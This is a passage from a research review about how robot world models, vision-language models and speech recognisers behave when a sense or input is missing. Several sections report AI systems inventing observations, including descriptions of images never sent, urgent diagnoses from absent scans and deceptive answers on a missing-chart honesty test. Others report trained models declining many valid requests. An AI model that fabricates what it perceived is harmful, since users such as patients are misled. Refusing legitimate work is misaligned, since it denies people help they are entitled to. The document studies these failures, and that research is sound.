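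The average gain of 33% therefore includes two tasks where the improvement could be due to chance. Touch had its largest effect on predictions of the cloth that should have stayed still. In one recording, the hand made a wiping motion just above the cloth without touching it. The vision-only model predicted that the cloth would move and crumple, while the model with touch predicted a position much closer to the real one. A camera gives little information about such a small gap, and most wiping motions in the training data presumably did move the cloth.

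Both models then planned movements for the real robot. Each goal was given as a picture, so touch could help only through what the model had learned and through the sensor reading at the start of each plan. Both models succeeded every time at pressing a button. The model with touch did better by 10% at pushing fruit, 11% at stacking cubes, 31% at wiping and 35% at reaching for an object and then pushing it. In that last task, the vision-only plans typically left the hand just above the object, so the push missed it.

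These last results are weak evidence about the size of the benefit. Each model had five trials per task, so one extra success would raise a task's success rate by 20 percentage points, and the gains of 10% and 11% can't be simple counts of successes. The scene and objects also stayed the same throughout. But the hovering hand is the failure one would expect from a model that can't distinguish touching from nearly touching.

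*TacDyn-WAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) added touch to a model that predicts future images and chooses actions. Average success rose from 55.8% to 81.5% across eight simulated tasks with 100 attempts each, and from 40% to 71% across five real tasks with 20 attempts each. The extended model was somewhat larger and had extra training stages, so touch may not account for the whole gain. When the team removed only the part that predicts future touch, simulated success fell to 67.9%.

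The form in which the model predicts touch also matters. When Wang and colleagues had it predict touch in a form designed for reconstructing the sensor's pixels, success fell to 62%, lower than with no touch prediction. A slight shift in how the gripper holds a key can change the sensor image a lot. After such a shift, the images no longer resembled those in the demonstrations, and the model's predictions guided its actions poorly.

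The robot inserted an HDMI plug in 12% of attempts both with and without touch. The demonstrations of that task were short and nearly perfect, so the touch readings hardly varied and the model had little to learn from them. A robot's touch input can therefore be narrow during training even when its sensor works.

Robots can also recover some of the missing information without fingertip sensors. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a world model that combines two camera views, a memory of earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. A wrist camera can show what the hand hides from an outside camera, and memory helps the model keep track of an object hidden from both cameras. Jain and colleagues found joint positions particularly important for soft objects, where the gripper's width is informative because a gripper that stops before fully closing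 is probably holding something.

Success rates inside this model had a 0.87 correlation with those on the real robot. By contrast, the models in Higuera and colleagues' comparison received only one outside camera view, wrist movements, and whether the hand was set to open or closed. A second camera or finger-joint readings might therefore have provided some of the advantage they found for touch, at lower cost.

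*DexTacWAM* (2026) compares matched models with and without touch and reports a less striking result, that adding touch preserved the quality of the predicted video. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gains on object permanence, because whether a finger touches a cloth changes very few pixels. A measure averaged over the whole image can miss that change, just as it can miss a false cyst in a scan.

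### Planners that assume a sense they lack

Some robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to turn a spoken or written request into a list of steps. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such planners decline requests they can't properly carry out. Their benchmark, from May 2026, pairs photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions. Some refer to an object that isn't there, and others are ambiguous or contradictory. Another 1,067 need an ability the robot lacks. The robot has only a camera and a gripper, so it can't answer whether an orange smells bad.

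None of the six models abstained reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39% of the instructions, while Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. GPT-5.4 abstained less when it had more time to reason. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a workaround when it should stop.

The team used another model to sort GPT-5.4's failures by type, so the counts are approximate. In 188 cases, the planner proposed a physical test, such as squeezing or lifting an object, to find out one of its properties, although the robot had no sensor to measure the result. Some of these plans might work on a real robot, because many grippers can measure their own width or the force of their motors, but in the benchmark the robot would learn nothing from squeezing.

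Proposing the squeeze isn't yet confabulation, because the planner hasn't reported a result. The robot would be confabulating if it squeezed an avocado, received no reading and reported that the avocado felt ripe. The planner's error comes earlier, when it is mistaken about the robot's input channels. People judge ripeness by squeezing, and text describes them doing so, so a model that learned from text is likely to propose squeezing as the next step.

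Prompting can easily correct this, at least in part. On 1,000 of the instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to abstain raised Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. As in the tests on abstract nouns, the models had information that they didn't use unless prompted. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. Researchers would also have to include requests that the robot can carry out to find out whether the new prompt helps it recognize which instructions to refuse or just makes it refuse more often.

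### Hallucination from thin data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied the problem of too little experience. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. It also records every action, and the simulators are available for collecting more data. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing.

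The model has three stages. An encoder compresses each video frame into a short code, a second network predicts the next code from the past codes and the action, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the present scene wrong. Given a new maze, they may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
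- In action-marginalised hallucination, the model largely ignores the action and predicts a typical future. The researchers detect this by shuffling the actions among recordings and checking whether the prediction error barely changes.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout drifts into impossible events. For example, after a point in the game Pong, the ball may jump straight back into play.

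They also developed three warning signals, none of which needs the right answer. For the first, the software decodes a predicted code z into an image and encodes that image again:

warning = ‖z − Encode(Decode(z))‖

A large difference suggests that the predicted frame is unlike anything the encoder learned to handle. Like the diffusion models in the previous section, the world model turns noise into a prediction in several steps. The second signal is high if the model's estimate of the final result keeps changing between the later steps. The third measures how much predictions from different random starts differ. Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each by the usual amount of movement.

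On about 9,000 recordings held back from training, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. The signals also identified the tasks in which the model ignored actions, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, and those in which rollouts diverged, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. The divergence result is less impressive than it looks because the amount of movement in the scene alone scored 0.93. A rollout counted as divergent if it was no better than repeating the last real frame, which depends heavily on how much the scene moves.

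These results seem much better than those of Tian and colleagues, whose scores barely separated failing plans from good ones, but the two teams ran different tests. Hansen and Wang tested their signals on recorded behaviour, while Tian and colleagues tested plans that a search had selected for looking successful. It is also easier to tell a hard task from an easy one than to tell apart two plans for the same task. The teams used different signals, so Hansen and Wang's might still hold up better during planning. Until somebody tests this, a correlation of 0.80 on ordinary recordings does not show that a robot can detect its own bad plans.

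### What 50 recordings can fix

At first, the world model's rollouts on the ten new tasks were much less accurate than a prediction that just repeated the last frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 recordings per task in several different ways and continued training a separate copy of the model on each resulting set. In one version, the software rolled out possible actions and carried out those with the highest value of the first warning signal in the simulator, so the robot practised where the model was most likely to be wrong. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot used each model to plan.

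| Extra recordings for each new task | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 with no movement | 0.163 |
| 50 with random movement | 0.228 |
| 50 targeted by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| 50 from an expert program | 0.362 |
| 50 from a person playing | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Random actions without planning scored 0.118. Targeted practice raised the score by about 18% compared with adding no new data, and came within about 10% of the result from expert or human recordings. It also made the rollouts more accurate than the frozen frame. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences between them mean little.

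With the same number of recordings, the score ranged from 0.163 to 0.362, and two of the sets left the model worse at planning than it was with no new data. Coverage therefore mattered more than the number of recordings. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the number of training frames for a task predicted hallucination poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence. Near-identical frames, such as those of a robot standing still, add little coverage even when there are many of them.

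Rebalancing the existing data also helped. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the training frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. When Hansen and Wang trained the model further with every task weighted equally, all three warning signals fell and rollouts became more accurate. They compared the result with the model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

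Perceptual hallucination provides the clearest evidence that training coverage matters. The researchers' encoder and decoder reproduced frames from the new tasks poorly, while a published alternative trained on far more varied video reproduced them about as well as familiar frames. After training on recordings from the new tasks, the researchers' encoder and decoder did slightly better than the alternative. The frames contained all the necessary information from the start, so the encoder's narrow training must have caused the errors.

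### More data or another sensor?

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage. That is a reasonable reading of their experiments, in which the simulated camera usually shows what matters. They acknowledge that real robots, which have noisy sensors and see only part of the world, may be different. The touch experiments give a reason to think so. Higuera and colleagues trained two models on the same demonstrations, and the one with touch still predicted better.

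Coverage still matters when a robot has touch. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) kept the robot's sensors and its five hours of robot data the same and added recordings of human touch. The overlap between predicted and real areas of contact, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.415 without human data to 0.417 with 10 hours, 0.534 with 50 hours and 0.588 with 100. *ViTacWorld* (2026) also reports fewer hallucinated contacts in a model with more training on vision and touch. N0-TWAM, a rival touch model in Wang and colleagues' comparison, succeeded in 84.5% of attempts after its full initial training and 65.4% when that training used a fifth of the data.

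Even a model with touch and plenty of recordings can predict the wrong outcome. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that a model may predict steady contact after an object has slipped, even though every frame looks plausible. They tested robot controllers both in their vision-and-touch model and in the real world. The success rates in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.60, which rose to 0.89 when they also trained the model to predict whether the task had succeeded. Both versions used the same sensors, so the first model's weakness came from its training objective.

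Statisticians have a formula for the earlier distinction between uncertainty from an ambiguous input and uncertainty from lack of knowledge. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to a robot's actions, but it works equally well for predictions:

total variance = average variance within each plausible model + variance between the models' average predictions

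The first part is called aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. A model counts as plausible if it fits the training data.

In the cup example, count a rising cup as 1 and a cup that stays put as 0. Suppose there is little data and two models fit it equally well. One gives the cup a 100% chance of rising and the other 60%, so the average is 80%. The variance within the models is 0 for the first and 0.24 for the second, or 0.12 on average. The variance between them is 0.04, so the total is 0.16. Now suppose that much more data shows that the true figure for this camera view is 80%. Both models now predict 80%, so the variance between them falls to zero, but the average variance within them rises to 0.16 and the total stays the same. The extra data has made the model better calibrated without making the cup more predictable. A touch sensor that always detects a grip would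 reduce the total to zero.

Hansen and Wang's third warning signal mixes these two parts. They treat disagreement between random starts as a sign of missing knowledge, but a well-trained model of the ambiguous cup should show it rising in 80% of samples and stationary in 20%, so its samples would disagree even with unlimited data. A robot that used this signal to choose what to practise could keep returning to the cup and learn nothing new. The first signal might have the opposite weakness and stay low, because a stationary cup and a rising one are both familiar images.

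To separate the effect of missing touch from that of too little data, researchers would need to vary the sensors and the amount of data in the same experiment. They could record vision and touch together for many hours, then train models with and without touch on increasingly large portions of the recordings. A comparison at a single size, such as Higuera and colleagues' 124 demonstrations, can't separate the two effects. Those demonstrations total less than an hour and a half, and touch may only have helped the model learn faster from so little data. With enough video, the vision-only model might have learned to detect contact from shadows or the angle of a finger.

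| Main cause of the errors | Vision-only model as data grows | Advantage of touch as data grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thin data | Errors keep falling | Shrinks towards zero |
| Missing touch | Errors stay high | Remains |
| Both | Errors fall, then level off | Shrinks, but not to zero |

The test set should include matched pairs with the same camera history, joint positions and next action but different contact. A vision-only model that predicts a single future must make the same prediction for both members of a pair, so at most half of its predictions on these pairs can be correct, however much data it has. The researchers should also train a control model of the same size, with the same number of inputs, on touch readings taken from unrelated moments. Any advantage the real touch model had over this control would have to come from the information in the readings.

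Simulators like those behind MMBench2 would be a good place to start, because researchers can control the contact, hide it from the camera and add any amount of sensor noise. They would then need real recordings to establish how often hidden contact matters in ordinary work. If it's rare, most robots would gain more from practice than from new touch sensors. Designers of cars that drive by camera alone face the same choice between more footage and another sensor.

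## Vision-language models asked about an image that was never sent

When someone asks a vision-language model about a photograph and the upload fails, the model receives the question but no visual input, whereas a robot without touch sensors still has its camera. Any description of the photograph would have to come from the model's prior, so the model should report that no image arrived.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models describe images they were never sent. The paper calls such a description a mirage if the model gives it without expressing doubt or acknowledging that it is only assuming an image. It uses "hallucination" for false details added to a task whose basic setting is real, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage, which is an extreme form of confabulation, the setting itself is false.

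### The Phantom-0 test

The team's test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, handwriting and circuit diagrams. Every question asks about an image that was not provided. The team sent the questions through companies' developer interfaces (APIs) with no further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could also be read as general ones. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Answers that did neither counted as mirages.

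The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Three models were asked to identify the same nonexistent object in the sky. One answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon, and each cited visible features such as rings or craters.

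The judge's rule probably overstates the rate somewhat. If a model answered a question about signs of eye disease with a general list of signs to look for, the rule would count that answer as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing photograph.

Mirages were rarer in the companies' own chat apps, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that the apps have extra safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised the apps' rate to a similar level.

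### Does the question invite the mistake?

Someone who asks what kind of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, and in ordinary use there nearly always is. A model might therefore be right to assume an image, and the test could be measuring politeness towards a confused user. This objection has some force when the prompt makes a false statement about attachments, or when a multiple-choice test requires exactly one answer. A model that picks a letter as instructed is guessing, and it confabulates only if it also describes the missing image.

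For most of Phantom-0, however, the objection confuses evidence that the user meant to send an image with evidence that the image arrived. The wording of the question is good evidence of the user's intent but poor evidence that the image arrived. The model has much better evidence in its own input, because a picture normally enters a vision-language model as a long series of tokens or similar inputs, and here there were none. This evidence is unambiguous, since the input is either present or absent. A model that assumed there was an image could also avoid a mirage, under the team's definition, by stating that assumption.

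Training can also teach a model not to answer as if it had seen a missing image. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that uses questions about scientific charts with all the charts removed. The older o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. During training, OpenAI had removed important content, such as images, from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembled this training, which may partly explain why 9% is so far below the rates on Phantom-0. Asadi and colleagues also tested models with their reasoning reduced or switched off.

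### Rates in later models

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for the next two versions on the same kind of test.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to prompts with rules such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to mention a missing chart. GPT-5.2 followed the rule and produced a number. This explains the higher rate under strict rules, but not why the rate under lenient rules also rose from 34% to 54%. Over the same two versions, deception in real user traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so the increase would not have been visible in an overall honesty score. The August and December figures may not be strictly comparable, because the later document describes counting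 any attempt to answer.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on avoiding invented input when prompts referred to missing context, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Missing context can include files and earlier messages as well as images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists no missing-image test among its baseline safety evaluations, but reports that in health conversations the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at seeking context when information might be missing. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but that claim concerns ambiguous instructions, not missing input.

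None of these results includes a missing-image rate for the leading models of late 2026. The older rates are a poor substitute because they ranged from 9% to 89% across versions released within about four months. Each new version therefore needs its own test, with and without strict output rules.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also examined what a model invents by asking Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image that it was never sent: a skin mole, a heart trace (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. They repeated each request with 200 random seeds, numbers that vary the model's output while everything else stays the same.

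"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common. Many of the diseases were urgent, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The false statement about an attachment may explain why the model assumed there was an image, but not why the images it imagined so often showed disease.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy, so the typical mole a model has learned may be cancerous, although most moles are harmless. The request for a "final diagnosis" may also have encouraged the model to name a disease. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, the model makes two errors from the banana shop example together, inventing an observation and relying on a prior that is wrong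 for ordinary patients.

### How much of a test score survives without images

Companies often measure visual understanding with standard sets of questions about images. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six such benchmarks and gave the questions to four models. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing any images. With the images, it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 71%. Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

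The mirage score does not correct for random guessing. On a test of yes/no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would also have a mirage score of 71%, even if the questions contained no clues. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, uses yes/no questions. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so if every question had five, random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results gives 23.8 / 41.5, or 57%, which is still a large share to get from text alone.

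High scores without images show that a model can pass much of the benchmark without looking, which makes the benchmark a weak test of sight. They don't prove that the model ignores images when it has them, since a person who could guess that a banana is yellow may still look at it before answering.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To test how well a model could answer from text clues alone, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers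 in its original training.

Training can't give this model information about a particular patient's lungs, so the question and its four answer options must contain clues to the right answer. Some clues could be medical, since certain conditions are more common than others. Others could come from how people or software wrote the questions. If the correct option were usually the most cautiously worded, a model could learn that from 100,000 examples, but a radiologist would have no reason to know it.

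The result is therefore evidence against the benchmark, but not much evidence about radiologists. GPT-4o mini's perfect score on colour comparisons may have had a similar cause. Asked about a real X-ray without answer options, the text-only model would have no basis for an answer.

### Why accuracy falls when models are told to guess

Test designers often look for such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method underestimates the problem. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in five and equal in two.

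The team suggests that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question, while one that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in how such questions usually go. Naming the benchmark was enough to raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical benchmarks, which fits the idea that models have learned patterns specific to each test. But the model told to guess was also told to explain its choice, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. The team did not examine the model's internal activity, so the idea that models work in these two separate ways remains a guess based on scores.

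### Removing questions that need no image

The team's remedy, B-Clean, leaves out the instruction to guess. Researchers give the benchmark, without images, to every model they want to compare. They remove each question that any model gets right, then test all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table gives the results for three models.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
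| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the last two benchmarks, so text clues may have affected the original rankings.

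If three models guessed at random and independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so B-Clean would remove almost half of a perfect benchmark. The removal of about three-quarters of the questions therefore doesn't show that three-quarters were faulty. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that many causes contribute to the removals and that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved.

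The cleaned scores are also biased downwards. The filter keeps only questions that each model got wrong from the text, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is slightly below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This could happen if the model often kept its text-based answer after receiving the image, although the remaining questions may also just be harder.

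### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way vision-language models learn. In standard training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and its penalty, or loss, depends on how much probability it gave to the correct answer A. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The difference in their average loss is

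loss without image − loss with image = I(A; V | Q)

where the right-hand side is the information that the image provides about the answer once the question is known. If 1% of bananas are green and every question asks about a banana's colour, even a perfect image is worth only 0.08 bits per question on average. Training then gives a model little reason to look.

The loss also doesn't train the model to handle a missing image, because ordinary training data contains no such cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had received a typical image for the question. This is an assumption about how models generalise, and it doesn't follow from the formula above.

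One experiment tested the role of training data by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on different sets of examples. The test included black images, wrong images from the same field (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and wrong images from a different field. The table shows how often each copy produced a mirage and how often it wrongly declined to answer when given the correct image.

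| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Correct image declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

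More training on ordinary examples made the problem much worse. Channel monitoring involves detecting whether an input is present and judging whether it is the right one. Adding black images to the training data helped only with the first. The model learned to recognise a black image, but not to check whether an image fits the question. Learning to decline unanswerable questions didn't carry over to bad images either.

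### The cost of declining

The full training method adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to match questions with the right images. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the method reduced mirages from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images from the same field, which are the hardest to detect.

In a weighted sample, human reviewers confirmed only about 60% of the mirages the automated judge flagged, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training. A text-only judge like the one used for Phantom-0 did worse, at 48%, but it also assessed answers about wrong images, which it couldn't see.

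The training also makes models decline questions they could have answered. In the table above, the best-trained copy declined 22% of questions with the correct image. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests arrive with a bad image. The original model would produce about four or five mirages and decline 16 valid requests, while the trained copy would produce fewer than one mirage but decline about 220 valid requests. That trade-off might be worthwhile in a hospital if a person reviews the declined cases, but most users of a general chatbot wouldn't accept it. Ahmed and colleagues were able to reduce wrongful refusals by adjusting the model's threshold after training. In one case, they fell from 29% to 10%, with mirages at 10%.

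A separate detector can also reduce mirages. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used CLIP to compare each image with its question before releasing a model's answer. This lowered the mirage rate of 14 vision-language models from between 57% and 75% to 7.5%. In Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, the best detectors prevented about as many mirages as the trained model but left fewer correct answers, since a detector can only block an answer, not improve it.

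A missing image is the easiest case to detect, because the program that sends the request can count the attachments and stop if there are none. Models need a learned check to detect images that are present but black, outdated or from the wrong patient.

### Signs inside the model

A model may also rely on its prior when it has the correct image, and its answer may not show this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models. They asked each question with and without its image, then labelled the answer given with the image. They labelled it mirage-like if the two answers matched and used similar words, and sound if the model without the image said that it couldn't see one. They left out unclear cases.

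The labels might reflect the topic of a question. To control for this, the team had another model rephrase each question four times, then looked for pairs of phrasings that produced different labels for the same image. Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label in 57% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier given only the wording of the answers scored 45% to 67%. The probes did better than the classifier in every comparison, though in one case by little more than a percentage point.

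Another probe used the difference between a model's activity with and without the image, and scored 71% to 97%. But the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the image, so this probe had a much easier task. A developer would have to run every question twice to use it, and comparing the two answers directly might then do almost as well.

The labels are uncertain. If a scan shows pneumonia and the model would have guessed pneumonia without seeing it, the two answers match even if the model read the scan correctly.

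Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two failures produce mirages. In the first, which they call textual bias, the model works out the answer from the words alone. In the second, a spurious image, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. Cleaning up benchmark questions could fix the first but probably not the second.

Their evidence comes from differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where another model judged that 98% of the questions that produced mirages needed an image. The figure was 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The team also measured how much the question text helps a model find the right answer:

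text benefit = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | no question)

where the second term uses only the prompt "What is the answer?" For the smaller model, the average benefit was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. A value of 1.20 means that the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD, the text made the right answer less likely, so the team argues that mirages there must involve an imagined picture.

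The argument is suggestive at best. VQA-RAD differs from the other benchmarks in many ways, including its question format. Two distinct failures might have been easier to detect separately, but the probes did no better when the researchers trained separate ones on questions that did and didn't need an image. The researchers present the split as a hypothesis. A stronger test would alter the model's internal activity and check whether the supposed picture disappears from the answer. Balcells and colleagues used a similar approach when they overwrote a model's beliefs.

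### When expectation overrules a visible image

A strong prior can also override an image that arrived intact. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a dog edited to have five legs and answer that it has four. If one dog photograph in a million shows five legs, and the model miscounts four legs as five 1% of the time, a count of five is right only about once in 10,000 cases. Answering "four" is then sensible for ordinary photographs but wrong for a test made up of edited ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' related test with mismatched images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before any extra training, treated the wrong image as if it supported the question in 38% of cases when the image came from the same field and 24% when it came from another. Larger models in the same family did better, with the rate across black and wrong images together falling from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.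 These figures show how often a model's expectations about the question prevailed over the image, but they can't be read as error rates for edited animals, because a whole wrong image is easier to notice than one extra leg.

A model's inputs can also contradict each other. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asked a question about it. They then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that the model should abstain in about 98% of cases. The better models abstained, or otherwise gave the expected answer, in 33% to 82% of cases, and two models almost never abstained. Average confidence stayed between about 60% and 100%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 2.0's accuracy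 on intact inputs from 90% to 96%, but lowered its rate of correct abstention from 81% to 51%. All ten models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

The team also reports that models abstained too often when two inputs had been replaced. That criticism is less convincing, because a model that receives a video of a dog, the sound of a bell and a text about thunder can't tell which one is original unless the answer options rule out the other two.

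When only one input is replaced, the other two still agree, so a good model should rely on those two. Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 for the video, which suggests that the models gave the text too much weight. Replacing the sound had almost no effect, perhaps because the models correctly ignored the replacement, or because they barely used sound at all.

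## Speech recognition when nobody is speaking

A silent recording, unlike a missing image, does give the model input, and that input is good evidence that nobody spoke. The correct transcript is blank, but Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often outputs words anyway. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, and it output words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97% of clips of music without speech. Developers were still downloading large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month in 2026, and several newer recognisers were trained on Whisper's transcripts.

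### How the decoder fills silence

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, describe how Whisper works. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a transcript is

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ | sound) = P(t₁ | sound) × P(t₂ | sound, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | sound, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

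Each token depends on the sound and on the tokens already written. With real speech, the earlier words help identify unclear ones. After "a bunch of", for example, a muffled word is more likely to be "bananas" than "bandanas".

Suppose that on a silent clip the decoder gives a 40% probability to "Thanks" and 33% to the marker that ends the transcript. If it takes the most likely token each time, it writes "Thanks". The recording contains no information about the next word, but "Thanks" narrows the options a lot, so the decoder might give "for" 95%, "watching" 90% and then the end marker 90%. A small difference in probability at the first step has produced a whole sentence, and the decoder gave a high probability to every word after the first.

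This confidence also makes Whisper's built-in check for silence fail. OpenAI trained the model to output a no-speech marker, but found that the marker's probability alone didn't identify silence reliably enough. By default, the software skips a segment only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1, or about 37% per token. In the example the average is −0.29, so the software keeps the invented sentence.

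Whisper's internal activity differs between silence and speech. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *The Null Token Knows*, fitted linear probes to six sizes of Whisper. From the first decoder layer onwards, the probes separated 630 clips without speech from 430 with speech almost perfectly, though they may have partly learned to recognise which collection a clip came from. Yet some word usually scored higher than the end marker, both at the start of the invented text and at most later positions. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found a similar signal in the encoder. Adjusting the encoder's activity reduced how often large-v3 invented text from 87% to 27%, so the signal can influence the output.

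### Where the stock phrases come from

Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of web audio and the accompanying transcripts. Radford and colleagues removed many poor transcripts, including some that covered only part of the speech or were misaligned with the audio. If any misaligned transcripts remained, a closing caption such as "Thanks for watching" could have been paired with silence or music.

Training also included segments without speech, but at a reduced rate, which could have made the problem worse. Suppose that 1,000 silent segments have blank transcripts and 100 have leftover captions, 60 of which start with "Thanks". A recogniser trained on all of them should give a blank transcript a probability of about 91%. If the developers keep only one in 20 of the blank transcripts, 50 remain, and "Thanks" becomes the most likely start, at 40%, compared with 33% for a blank transcript.

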